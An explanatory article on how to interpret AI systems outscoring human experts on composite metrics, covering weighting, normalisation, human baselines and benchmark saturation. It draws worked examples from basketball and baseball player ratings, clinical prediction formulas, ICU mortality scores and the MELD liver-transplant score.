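# What it means when AI outscores human experts on a composite metric

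## Composite metrics and four readings of an AI win

A composite metric is a single score computed by a chosen rule from several measured quantities, called components. People use such scores as proxies for things that no single instrument can measure, like a country's technological standing, a doctor's reasoning or a basketball player's worth to a team. Each component has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the total.

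Statisticians have long built composite scores to compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, cites a review that found more than 160. Its running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight quantities, including patents, internet access and years of schooling, into one number per country. AI researchers also use composite scores. A leaderboard often ranks systems by their average over several tests, and engineers score a chip layout by a weighted sum that includes wire length and crowding.

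AI systems now outscore human experts on many composite metrics. Such a win can mean that the AI does the job better, but it can also mean much less. Interpreting it starts with how the score is calculated.

### Building the score

The builder of a composite metric chooses the components, normalises them, weights them and adds them up. Normalisation means rescaling the components to a common range, because components in different units, such as patents per head and years of schooling, can't sensibly be added. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* also tells builders to adjust the components so that a higher number always means better performance. An error count, for example, has to be reversed before it is included.

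The most common recipe is

S = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ)/(bᵢ − aᵢ)

where

- S is the composite score;
- xᵢ is the raw value on component i;
- aᵢ and bᵢ are the bottom and top of that component's scale, so that the fraction runs from 0 to 1;
- wᵢ is the component's weight, and the weights sum to 1;
- Σ means "add this up over all the components".

S then also runs from 0 to 1, and many builders multiply it by 100.

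Someone has to choose the scale ends a and b. They can be fixed, like 0 and 100 on an exam, or they can be the worst and best values among the systems being compared. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, a and b are the lowest and highest scores among the models tested on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). A model's composite can therefore change when another model joins the comparison, even if its own answers stay the same. The report gives half the total weight to general benchmarks and half to specialised ones, then splits each half evenly among its benchmarks. If one group had two benchmarks and the other five, each benchmark in the smaller group would count for 25% of the total and each in the larger group for 10%.

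### How weights pick the winner

Suppose a metric for written reports has three components, each scored from 0 to 100. An expert and an AI each write a report on the same topic.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity | Score, equal weights | Score, completeness counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90 | 60 | 80 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| AI | 80 | 95 | 50 | 75 | 80 |

With equal weights, the expert wins 76.7 to 75. If completeness counts for half and the other two criteria for a quarter each, the AI wins 80 to 72.5 on the same two reports. The AI takes the lead once completeness counts for a little over 36% of the total, only slightly more than the third it has under equal weights.

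Normalisation can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose the builder notices that nobody scores below 50 on completeness and rescales that component so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. The expert's 60 becomes 20 and the AI's 95 becomes 90. With nominally equal weights, the AI now wins 73.3 to 63.3, because halving the component's range doubles the effect of each raw point on the composite.

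Adding the components together is also a choice. In a sum, a high score on one component offsets a low score on another, as the AI's 95 for completeness does for its 50 for brevity. To limit this, the metric's designer can use a geometric mean, which multiplies the components and takes the root of the product, so low values reduce the total more. With equal weights, this increases the expert's lead from 1.7 points to 3.2.

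The OECD handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method produced them. Even equal weights reflect a judgement that every component is worth the same. They can introduce an error that is easy to miss when two components measure nearly the same thing, because whatever the two have in common counts twice.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found this in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by six tests. Two of the tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests, and a different model came first in 38% of the draws. When they kept the weights close to equal, the winner still changed 12% of the time. The model that led on equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on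 the mathematics test.

Weights don't always matter this much. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a store, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. Raising reliability to 0.4, or counting business results alone, left the top four models in the same order. The published figures imply that the winner stayed first because it led on both business results and reliability, so moving weight from one to the other could not hurt it. The choice of weights can decide the winner only when contestants lead on different components. That is a realistic possibility when a human competes against a machine with very different strengths.

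### From score to outcome

People almost always want a high composite score because of the outcome it is meant to stand for, such as a patient recovering, a chip running or a team winning. An outcome test measures that outcome separately from the score and checks whether higher scores go with better outcomes.

The OECD handbook runs a simple test by plotting the Technology Achievement Index against national income per head. The index accounts for 47% of the variation in income among OECD countries, a correlation of about 0.69. The handbook adds two cautions that also apply to AI. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, because rich countries may buy technology rather than grow rich from it. And if the outcome is one of the index's components, the builder has to remove it first, or the test partly compares the index with itself.

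When a correlation is below 1, the predicted outcome is closer to the mean than the score is, an effect people tend to underrate. In Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean*, the best straight-line prediction is the correlation times the score, with both score and outcome measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread within a group) from the mean. Lane's example is a student who scores 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on the math part of the SAT, the American college admission test. Math and verbal scores have a correlation of 0.835, so the best guess for the student's verbal score is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean.

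At a correlation of 0.3, a score 2 standard deviations above the mean predicts an outcome only 0.6 standard deviations above it. If both measures follow the bell curve, about one in four people with that score will have a below-average outcome. A lead shrinks in the same proportion. Someone who outscores a rival by one standard deviation has a predicted lead of 0.3 standard deviations in the outcome, and would come out ahead about 59 times in 100. The rest of the score reflects luck on the day, or abilities that don't affect the outcome.

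A correlation of 0.3 is not unfairly low. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.22 between cognitive test scores and job performance in data from this century. An earlier reanalysis of 20th-century data found 0.31.

All of this holds only for the population in which the correlation was measured, which does not include AIs. People with a wide knowledge of medicine tend to have clinical judgement too, plausibly because the same years of training produce both. A language model may well acquire one without the other. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this "population mismatch". The AI still gets a score, but the score need not predict what it predicted for people.

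There is some direct evidence that the link can fail in AI systems. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared language models' answers to human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in practical tasks. The rank correlations were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that behaved worse tended to score better on the questionnaires. A correlation can also change sign from one group of AI models to another. Among 188 well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and a reasoning test; across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, it was about +0.5. So we can't use the 0.3 from a human study to predict whether an AI's outcomes will be better or worse than its score suggests, and they have to be measured directly.

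### Four ways to read the gap

There are four ways to read an AI's win over experts on a composite metric. The AI may have improved the outcome the metric is meant to track. It may have scored higher through something that doesn't affect that outcome. The human baseline may have been too low. Or the scores may have been too close to the maximum, or too noisy, for the gap to mean anything. More than one of these can be true at once, and a weak human baseline doesn't prove that the AI is no better.

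A higher score is a real gain if the outcome is also better, and showing that requires testing the outcomes of the AI's own work. If the higher score comes from the design of the metric or the comparison and the outcome is no better, it is a metric artifact.

In the worked example above, the AI wins only because of completeness; it trails the expert by 10 points on accuracy and 30 on brevity. If the people who use these reports benefit only from accuracy, the expert's report serves them better, whatever the weights. A score can rise through the wrong component in this way without anyone cheating, but pressure to raise the score makes it more likely. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems optimise for it. Its best-known wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern,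 1997), an anthropologist's essay on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The human baseline is the score people get on the same metric, together with the conditions under which they earned it. The conditions can change how many models outscore people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and 20 AI models on 960 questions about images. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, got 66.9% right, and 13 of the models beat them. People who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked got 81.0% right on the same items, and only 6 models beat them. Either result could be reported as a comparison of AI and human vision. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one mentioned a time limit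 for the people it tested.

A careful protocol can also produce a low human baseline. On a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, while participants in *HumanVQA* scored 60.6% at best. The two figures come from different item sets and answer formats, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the *HumanVQA* participants saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details were probably too small for them to make out. A model that scores above 60.6% has therefore outscored people for whom the display made the task much harder.

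The ceiling is the region near the top of a scale where differences in score stop carrying information. Suppose an expert gets 90% on a test of 400 questions and an AI gets 92%. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance variation, is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share correct and n is the number of questions. This is about 1.5 points for the expert and 1.4 for the AI. If we treat the two results as independent, the gap must be about 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. Near the top of the scale, there may not be 4 points left to gain, especially if the answer key has a few errors.

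Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, applied a related test to 60 language benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that noise alone could produce. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separated the top models. That count depends on their strict choice to enter only the square root of the number of questions into the formula, which they made to stop a few very large test sets from dominating. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, though the order of the benchmarks barely changed. They also point out that crowding at the top can be good news. If the test is valid, it may mean that the models have mastered the task, although the test then no longer shows which of them is better.

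Averages can hide noise even when scores are well below the ceiling. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. It called a win fragile if the winner led on no more than 60% of the tasks, if its average lead was tiny compared with the variation between tasks, or if dropping a fifth of the tasks or fewer reversed the order. Between 39% and 75% of the wins were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. On one leaderboard, first and second place were 0.08% apart. But the size of a lead was a poor guide to its fragility, because a narrow lead with wins on most tasks is more reliable than a large average lead that comes from a few outliers.

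## Basketball and baseball ratings tested against coaches and scouts

Professional sport is one of the best fields for testing ratings against outcomes, because every game has a result, players change teams, and coaches show how they rate players by choosing who plays. Statisticians claimed to judge NBA basketball players better than coaches did long before anyone compared language models with experts, much as others had tested formulas against doctors' judgement.

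### Two ways to add up a box score

A box score records each player's baskets, missed shots, rebounds (catching the ball after a miss), assists (passes that lead to a basket), steals, blocks, turnovers and fouls. The Player Efficiency Rating (PER), devised by the ESPN columnist John Hollinger, combines these counts into one per-minute rating. Basketball Reference's *Calculating PER* gives the full formula, which adds the good events, subtracts the bad ones, each with its own weight, and divides by minutes played. The formula then adjusts for pace, because players on faster teams get more chances to record these events, and rescales the result so that the league average is 15 every season.

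Most of the weights come from two league averages. A possession is worth about one point, and the defending team rebounds about 70% of missed shots. A steal therefore adds about 1 point and an offensive rebound 0.7. A defensive rebound adds only 0.3, because the defending team would probably have got the ball anyway. A missed shot subtracts 0.7.

These weights favor players who shoot a lot. In a league where 60% of baskets are assisted and players make two baskets for every free throw, a two-point basket earns about 1.65 after the formula deducts the passer's share. Shooting neither helps nor hurts at the success rate p where 1.65p = 0.7(1 − p), which is about 30%. A player can therefore raise his PER by taking more two-point shots as long as he makes more than 30% of them, although NBA players as a group make nearly half of theirs.

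RotoWire's *Can Wins Produced change how you watch basketball?* explains how the economist David Berri built the Wins Produced metric. He ran regressions (fitted equations) on several seasons of data to link wins to the points a team scores and concedes per possession, then used the results to rate each player relative to the average for their position. An average player produces 0.10 wins per 48 minutes and a great one more than 0.30.

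Berri's simplified version, Win Score, adds 1 for each point, rebound and steal and subtracts 1 for each shot attempt and turnover. A made two-point shot nets +1 and a miss −1, so a player breaks even by making 50% of two-point shots instead of 30%. A defensive rebound adds 1 instead of 0.3.

The two ratings therefore favour different players. Lewin and Rosenbaum (2007), in *The Pot Calling the Kettle Black*, found that PER had a correlation of 0.83 with points scored and 0.33 with rebounds. For Wins Produced, the figures were 0.30 and 0.68. In the 2005–06 season, the high scorer Kobe Bryant ranked first on PER but outside the top ten on Wins Produced. Jeff Foster, a centre who contributed mainly by rebounding, ranked eighth on Wins Produced.

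Both formulas have little data on defence, because a box score doesn't record the shots that a defender forces to miss or deters an opponent from taking. Wins Produced divides the team's defensive results among its players according to minutes, so a poor defender gets the same credit per minute as a good teammate. PER leaves most of defence out. A 2007 blog post, *interpretation of symbols*, listed players whose coaches used them far more than their low PERs would suggest. Bruce Bowen, a defensive specialist, ranked 372nd and played 19 minutes a game more than expected. But coaches sometimes play the wrong people, and not every player on the list was better than his rating. The post cited defence to justify the minutes given to Bowen and two others, but not those given to Adam Morrison or Larry Hughes.

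### Why a good fit to past wins proves little

According to RotoWire's article, Berri's model can explain 95% of a team's wins. That result is close to guaranteed, so it isn't a strong test of the model against outcomes. Points scored and conceded almost determine wins, and when a formula divides a team's totals among its players, adding up the players' shares gives those totals back.

A player rating can correlate perfectly with team wins and still be wrong about individual players. If each team's wins are divided among its players in proportion to minutes played, the ratings add up to exactly the right number of wins for every team, but a star and a mediocre teammate who played the same minutes get the same rating. Dividing the wins in proportion to height would fit just as well. In *Why I'm not a WP fan*, mysticbb (2011) calculated that the correlation between Wins Produced and team wins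 was 0.94 with the team adjustment and 0.71 without it. Berri told RotoWire that the adjustment was not a "fudge" factor, because defence is a team activity and players should share the credit for it. That may be a reasonable assumption about basketball, but then the fit can't also serve as evidence that the individual ratings are right.

In *WINSCORE revisited*, Carta and Favero (2026) rebuilt Berri's method and found that it fits team results well in the NBA and the EuroLeague, and in both old and recent NBA seasons. This is decent evidence that the team-level relationship is stable. They chose not to run a prediction contest, and they describe their player ratings as measurement, without a causal claim. They also show why nobody can take the weights directly from the correlations. Offensive rebounds correlate with losing, because a team has to miss shots to get them.

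Retrodiction is a better test. The tester multiplies each player's rating from one season by the minutes he played in a later season, adds up the results for each team and compares the total with the team's wins. Using actual minutes brings in information that wasn't available when the ratings were made, but it makes the comparison fairer because no one could have predicted injuries from the ratings.

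Player ratings are best tested on teams whose rosters have changed. Suppose two teammates are worth 5 and 10 wins, and a rating swaps their values. As long as both stay, the errors cancel and the team's forecast is correct. If the overrated one leaves, the forecast is 5 wins too high for his new team and 5 too low for his old one. But a post on the Basketball Reference blog pointed out that players who change teams usually keep the same role, so the test rarely shows what would happen if a specialist had to become his team's main scorer.

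### Ratings against coaches' minutes

Adjusted plus-minus avoids the box score altogether. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, split each season into more than 60,000 stretches of play without a substitution and fitted the equation

D = β₀ + Σ βᵢXᵢ + ε

where

- D is the home team's scoring margin per 100 possessions in that stretch;
- Xᵢ is 1 if player i is on court for the home team, −1 if he is on court for the away team and 0 if he is not playing;
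- βᵢ is player i's estimated effect on the margin, with the other nine players held constant;
- β₀ is the home team's usual advantage, and ε is whatever the rest leaves unexplained.

Good defence, well-set screens and drawing defenders away from the basket all raise a player's rating if they affect the score. But the ratings are noisy, because teammates who nearly always play together are hard to tell apart and some players are on court too little for a stable estimate. Six of the surprising names in Rosenbaum's top 20 had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points, so their 95% margins of error were at least 8 points either way. For comparison, Kevin Garnett, who ranked first by a wide margin, was rated 19.3 points better than the average player.

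Rosenbaum then checked which box-score events were associated with a high adjusted plus-minus. At average levels, an extra offensive rebound per 40 minutes was worth 0.78 points per 100 possessions and an extra defensive rebound only 0.11. These values are much closer to Hollinger's weights than to Berri's. Of two players with the same box-score statistics, one who played 40 minutes a game was worth 2.16 points more than one who played 20. That difference is modest, about the same as the value of one extra steal per 40 minutes. Rosenbaum attributed it to coaches noticing contributions missing from the box score and rewarding them with playing time.

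Berri and two co-authors took a harsher view of the people who run teams, arguing in *The Wages of Wins* that someone could watch basketball for a thousand years and never learn why teams win without statistical analysis. Lewin and Rosenbaum tested this by treating coaches' decisions as a rival rating. They compared minutes per game, adjusted for team strength, with PER, Wins Produced, a variant of Wins Produced, points per game and the NBA's own simple efficiency score. Rosenbaum had himself criticized teams, telling the *New York Times* in 2005 that they paid for little more than "glory statistics".

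The first test was a retrodiction of team wins over the 27 seasons from 1980–81 to 2006–07, assuming perfect knowledge of future minutes and of how rookies and little-used players would perform. All six ratings correlated with actual wins at between 0.80 and 0.83, which is practically a tie given standard errors of about 0.02. This is not surprising, since all six included a team adjustment and good teams tend to stay good whichever player gets the credit.

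The second test asked how well past ratings predicted players' adjusted plus-minus, using the seasons from 2002–03 to 2006–07. The correlations were more spread out on this test, ranging from 0.35 to 0.49. In the forum thread *Are statmodel more Irrational than Irrational decision maker*, where sp6r=underrated (2011) quoted the paper's abstract, another member noted that Wins Produced did worse on this test than minutes per game, and that PER did best. Lewin and Rosenbaum concluded that simple models of how teams judge players often beat the more sophisticated ratings, and that statistical models "can be worse than 'staring.'"

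Past adjusted plus-minus did worst on both tests, with a correlation of 0.10 with team wins and 0.27 with its own later value. The 0.27 also limits how well any rating could have predicted later adjusted plus-minus. If players' true value didn't change and the noise in each season was independent, even a perfect rating would reach only about √0.27, or 0.52, and the best of the six was near that. So the test is good evidence that Wins Produced added little to what coaches knew, but weaker evidence that PER is a good measure of defence, because noise hid much of what the target should have captured.

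Berri's replies to general criticism, which he gave to RotoWire, mostly concern the weights. He said that halving the value of a rebound still left Ben Wallace as the most productive player of 2001–02, and that shooting efficiency affects the rating more than rebounding does. RotoWire also credits him with predicting that Philadelphia would benefit from trading the star scorer Allen Iverson for Andre Miller in 2006, and with getting the team's number of wins exactly right. Berri later changed the formula to allow for defensive rebounds that a player takes from his own teammates, and Boxscore Geeks, a site that publishes the rating, reported that the prolific rebounder Kevin Love still came out as a superstar. None of this answers the comparison with minutes. A ranking can change little under different weights and still credit the wrong player, and one trade is a very small sample.

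### What happened when rosters changed

The noise in adjusted plus-minus turned out to be partly curable. Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large player effects:

minimise Σ(D − predicted D)² + λΣβᵢ²

The rating of a player with few minutes now stays close to average unless the evidence is strong, and λ sets how strong it has to be. Sill tested the models on games left out of the fitting and found that this change nearly doubled the method's accuracy. Analysts call the result regularised adjusted plus-minus, or RAPM. Later versions pull each player's rating towards an informed guess, such as his rating from the year before, instead of the average.

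The blog analysis *2013 Retrodiction* (2013) tested these ratings on the 2012–13 season and estimated how the squared error grew with the share of minutes played by new players, excluding rookies.

| Rating | Typical error, all teams (wins) | Squared error, no new players | Squared error, half of minutes from new players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PER | 7.00 | 41.3 | 53.5 |
| Win Shares | 6.62 | −3.6 | 71.4 |
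| Wins Produced | 7.95 | 3.1 | 98.3 |
| RAPM, with last year's rating as starting guess | 6.74 | 24.8 | 57.4 |
| xRAPM | 5.67 | 16.4 | 41.4 |

Win Shares is another box-score rating that divides team defence among the players. xRAPM mixes RAPM with box-score statistics and height. The last two columns seem to come from straight lines fitted to the data, which would explain why one squared error is negative.

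When rosters were settled, Wins Produced looked almost perfect. When new players took half the minutes, it was off by about 10 wins (a squared error of 98.3), compared with 6.4 for xRAPM. A rating that gets the team's total right but divides it badly among the players would produce this pattern. PER's respectable figures were partly luck, because it had the largest overall error of the seven ratings when they were tested against the wins implied by teams' points scored and conceded. xRAPM's error was small, but the best analysts and the bookmakers achieved 5.94 that year without knowing anyone's minutes in advance.

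One season has only 30 teams, so the exact order is weak evidence. But Nylon Calculus' *What's the best advanced stat?* (2019) found a similar split with a different method. Wins Produced and Win Shares ratings varied nearly twice as much for players who changed teams as for players who stayed, while adjusted plus-minus and a related blend varied about equally in both groups. Some of the extra variation could be real, since players may do better or worse on a new team. But together with the 2013 results, misplaced credit is the more likely explanation.

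The newest results come from forecasting contests, which are messier tests because entrants also have to predict minutes. During the 2024–25 season, Crow's *2024-25 team win projection contest* calculated that the DARKO rating would be leading with an average error of 6.68 wins, and that the top four individual entries would all include RAPM in some form. The maker of MAMBA, another plus-minus rating, reported on TIMOTAIJ that its forecasts were on the right side of the bookmakers' line for 21 of 30 teams, against 16 for DARKO. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about once in 47 tries, and the contest ranked at least ten entries, so this result is suggestive at best. Blends of plus-minus and box-score data seem to have earned the most trust of any public ratings, mainly because they stay accurate when players change teams. Differences among these blends are much less certain.

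### PECOTA and the baseball scouts

Baseball should suit a formula better than basketball does, because most of the game is a series of matchups between one pitcher and one batter, and its statistics record who won each of them. Lewin and Rosenbaum thought that in baseball, unlike basketball, a model might have nearly the same information as an expert.

The forecaster Nate Silver tested this on prospects, young players not yet established in the major leagues. His system, PECOTA, projects a player's career from the careers of past players with similar statistics, age and build. In 2006 Silver used the projections alone to rank the top 100 prospects. The magazine *Baseball America* published its own top 100, which drew heavily on scouts who had watched the players.

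In his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Silver added up the wins that the players on each list had contributed to their major-league teams through 2011. PECOTA's choices were worth 546 wins and *Baseball America*'s 630, about 15% more. The result deserves some credit because it goes against Silver's own system, but it covers only one year's lists. The win totals also depend partly on the scouts, because teams listen to them when deciding whom to promote and how long to stay patient, and a player can't produce wins without playing.

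An older comparison at Baseball Prospectus, the publication that ran PECOTA, graded how prospects on three lists had turned out. Its writer called the result a dead heat. Changing the grades for two players was enough to move *Baseball America* into first place, with 3.69 against 3.64 for each of the other two lists.

Silver had not expected to beat the scouts in 2006. In Baseball Prospectus' *Lies Damned Lies PECOTA Takes on Prospects Introduction*, written a year after the first ranking, he called the list "emphatically not" a substitute for scouting. He did expect it to do well on pitchers, because he thought scouts underestimated how often young arms fail. Instead, Silver told Baseball Prospectus readers, PECOTA was too pessimistic about the best pitching prospects. It ranked Francisco Liriano 15th and Matt Cain 33rd, while *Baseball America* had them 6th and 10th. He suspected that luck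 played a part, but also that the magazine had become better at ranking pitchers, largely by paying more attention to statistics. So the "scouts" who won were already using some of the formula's information along with their own.

PECOTA also could not project players with little or no professional record, whom a scout could watch at a college game. But it was right about some players whom scouts doubted. According to a later review at Baseball Prospectus, it ranked the small infielder Dustin Pedroia fourth in 2006, and two years later he was his league's most valuable player. The same review lists misses on other infielders. PECOTA projected an excellent five years for Alexi Casilla and only decent ones for Troy Tulowitzki, who became a perennial All-Star.

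Silver responded by including scouting opinion. The 2007 list, Baseball Prospectus' *Lies Damned Lies The PECOTA Top 100*, showed PECOTA's ranks beside those from *Baseball America* and the prospect writer Kevin Goldstein, with warning flags for concerns about particular players. Baseball Prospectus billed the column as combining Silver's valuations with Goldstein's. Rosenbaum had done something similar in basketball by adding minutes per game, which reflected coaches' judgement, to his equation. In both sports, the experts' advantage came from seeing things the statistics missed, and recording their judgement as data could recover part of it.

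## Clinical scores tested against patients' outcomes and doctors' judgement

Psychologists tested formulas against experts long before Berri rated basketball players. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies of forecasts, such as who would do well academically and who would break parole, and the formulas consistently did better than skilled people. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, quotes Daniel Kahneman as saying that clinical psychologists met these findings with "hostility and disbelief."

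Later evidence mostly supported Meehl. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in nearly half, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. The rest were close to ties. Grove and Meehl had suspected that the experts' few wins came from chance and from having more information than the formula.

### Why crude weights work

Most of these formulas were weighted sums of a few numbers, with weights fitted to past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that the fitting was often unnecessary. An "improper" model's weights are set by some method other than a best fit to the outcome. They can be equal, or even random, as long as each component counts in the right direction. The table shows how well the predictions of people and three kinds of formula correlated with the outcome.

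| Outcome | People (average) | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, judged by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

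The graduate students who guessed other students' grades were hardly experts, and the committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 people. The first row is the better test against experts. The equal-weight formula did only slightly better there than the average psychologist, but only 5 of the 29 psychologists beat it, and none beat the fitted weights.

One reason is that a formula gives two identical files the same score, while a person's verdict can depend on the file they read just before. Several researchers fitted a formula to each judge's own predictions, without using the outcomes, and these copies usually predicted the outcomes better than the judges did. Dawes found that random weights did about as well as the copies. So the copies probably did better because they added things up the same way every time, not because the judges' weights were especially good.

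The other reason is that moderate changes in the weights often make little difference. Take two components, X and Y, rescaled to the same spread, with a correlation of r. One formula counts Y double and the other counts X double. The correlation between the two totals is

corr(X + 2Y, 2X + Y) = (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r)

The correlation between the two formulas' scores is 0.80 if the components are unrelated, which is the figure Dawes gives. It rises to 0.93 if the components have a correlation of 0.5, so the two formulas put people in nearly the same order. A small shift in weights could still change the winner in the earlier example of the written reports, because two contestants with similar totals and opposite strengths can swap places even when the correlation across a large group is high.

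Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the data. According to Dawes, they need 15 or 20 cases per component to do better than equal weights on new cases. The table is consistent with this. Fitted weights easily beat equal weights on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients for 11 components, but did worse on the data on grades, which had 90 students for 10 components.

Experts still have to choose the components. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they recorded predicted survival. Dawes concluded that people are "bad at integrating information" but good at knowing what to look for.

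All of these comparisons scored experts and formulas on something that happened later, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a death. Experts earned no credit for agreeing with the formula, and neither side earned any for a persuasive explanation, as AI systems can when graders compare their clinical reasoning with doctors'. But the outcomes were mostly short-term, and both sides' predictions correlated only weakly with them. Dawes also limited the claim to cases where the expert and the formula have the same information and it can be coded as numbers.

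### Doctors against scores in intensive care

Doctors at the bedside usually have more information than a scoring formula uses. Intensive care units use scores that combine measurements such as blood pressure, age and laboratory results into an estimated risk of death. Researchers have compared these estimates with doctors' predictions for the same patients.

Studies that test a clinical score against patients' outcomes usually report the result as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, a researcher tries every possible cut-off for calling a patient high-risk and plots the share of deaths each one catches (its sensitivity) against the share of survivors it wrongly flags. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half.

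Suppose two patients with predicted risks of 80% and 40% die, and three with 60%, 30% and 10% survive. This gives six pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. In five of them, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order, so it would stay at 0.83 if the doctor halved every risk, although the predictions would then be far too optimistic. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% die.

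In *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues (2006) reviewed 12 studies that compared doctors with clinical scores at predicting which patients would die, and the doctors were more accurate. In the seven studies that allowed a pooled AUC, doctors reached 0.85 and the scores 0.63. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a doctor would therefore rate the patient who died as the higher risk about 85 times in 100, and a score would do so about 63 times.

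The doctors' lead looks smaller across all 12 studies. Sinuff and colleagues compared diagnostic odds ratios, which divide the odds of a "will die" prediction among patients who died by the same odds among survivors. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times the scores' ratio (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08), compared with more than five times in the seven-study analysis. The doctors did better in both analyses, but the size of their lead is quite uncertain.

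Doctors can also influence the outcome they are predicting, which a score cannot do if nobody acts on it. If a doctor expects a patient to die, the team may be more willing to withdraw the ventilator, and the death then counts as a correct prediction. A research article by O'Brien and others in *Critical Care* cites earlier evidence that doctors' predictions strongly predict this kind of withdrawal. Some of those patients would have died anyway, so it is hard to know how much this contributes to the 0.85.

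Even so, doctors plausibly know useful things that the scores leave out, such as how a patient has responded to treatment over the past few hours. The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* describes a later test with 303 patients in five intensive care units. Doctors' and nurses' predictions of death were more accurate when they felt confident. A model that combined their predictions with clinical measurements did better than one that used the measurements alone.

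Sinuff and colleagues were cautious about using either method at the bedside. The comparison covered only the first 24 hours in intensive care, and they judged both methods moderately accurate overall, but not accurate enough to help much in deciding on treatment.

### MELD and the liver transplant list

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, is a composite metric that now helps to decide who gets a liver transplant. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic first built it for patients having a procedure to relieve pressure in the veins around the liver. Others then tested it on wider groups of patients with liver disease. The original formula is

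MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

where

- bilirubin is a waste pigment that builds up when the liver fails, in milligrams per decilitre of blood;
- INR measures how slowly the blood clots, since a healthy liver makes clotting proteins;
- creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, in the same units as bilirubin;
- ln is the natural logarithm, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 2 to 4.

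Values below 1 count as 1, creatinine above 4 counts as 4, and the rounded score can't go above 40. A patient with a bilirubin of 4.0, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 gets 5.24 + 6.58 + 3.88 + 6.43 = 22.13, which rounds to 22.

Wiesner and colleagues found in 2003 that MELD had an AUC of 0.83 for predicting death within three months among American liver transplant candidates. The older Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, in which doctors grade confusion and fluid in the abdomen by judgement, had an AUC of 0.76. Death is the outcome that matters here, so this comparison avoids the problem of drug trials that measure a surrogate endpoint such as tumour size. But MELD only ranks patients by their risk of dying without a transplant, and does not predict who would live longest with a new liver.

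In 2002 the United States began to rank most adult liver transplant candidates by MELD instead of relying heavily on waiting time. New registrations fell by about 12% that year, mainly among patients with low scores, who no longer gained much by joining the list early. Deaths on the list also fell, and survival after transplant did not decline even though sicker patients were getting the organs. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. It is still better evidence of MELD's usefulness than the AUC alone, because a score can predict deaths well without helping anyone prevent them.

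The new system put women at a disadvantage. Creatinine comes largely from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have a lower creatinine than a man whose kidneys work equally well. If the patient above had a creatinine of 1.2 instead of 1.5, her score would be 20 instead of 22, and she would wait behind an otherwise similar man whose creatinine was 1.5. Women on the list were less likely than men to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting, partly because many donor livers are too large for smaller patients. A formula can have a good AUC across all patients and still underrate one group.

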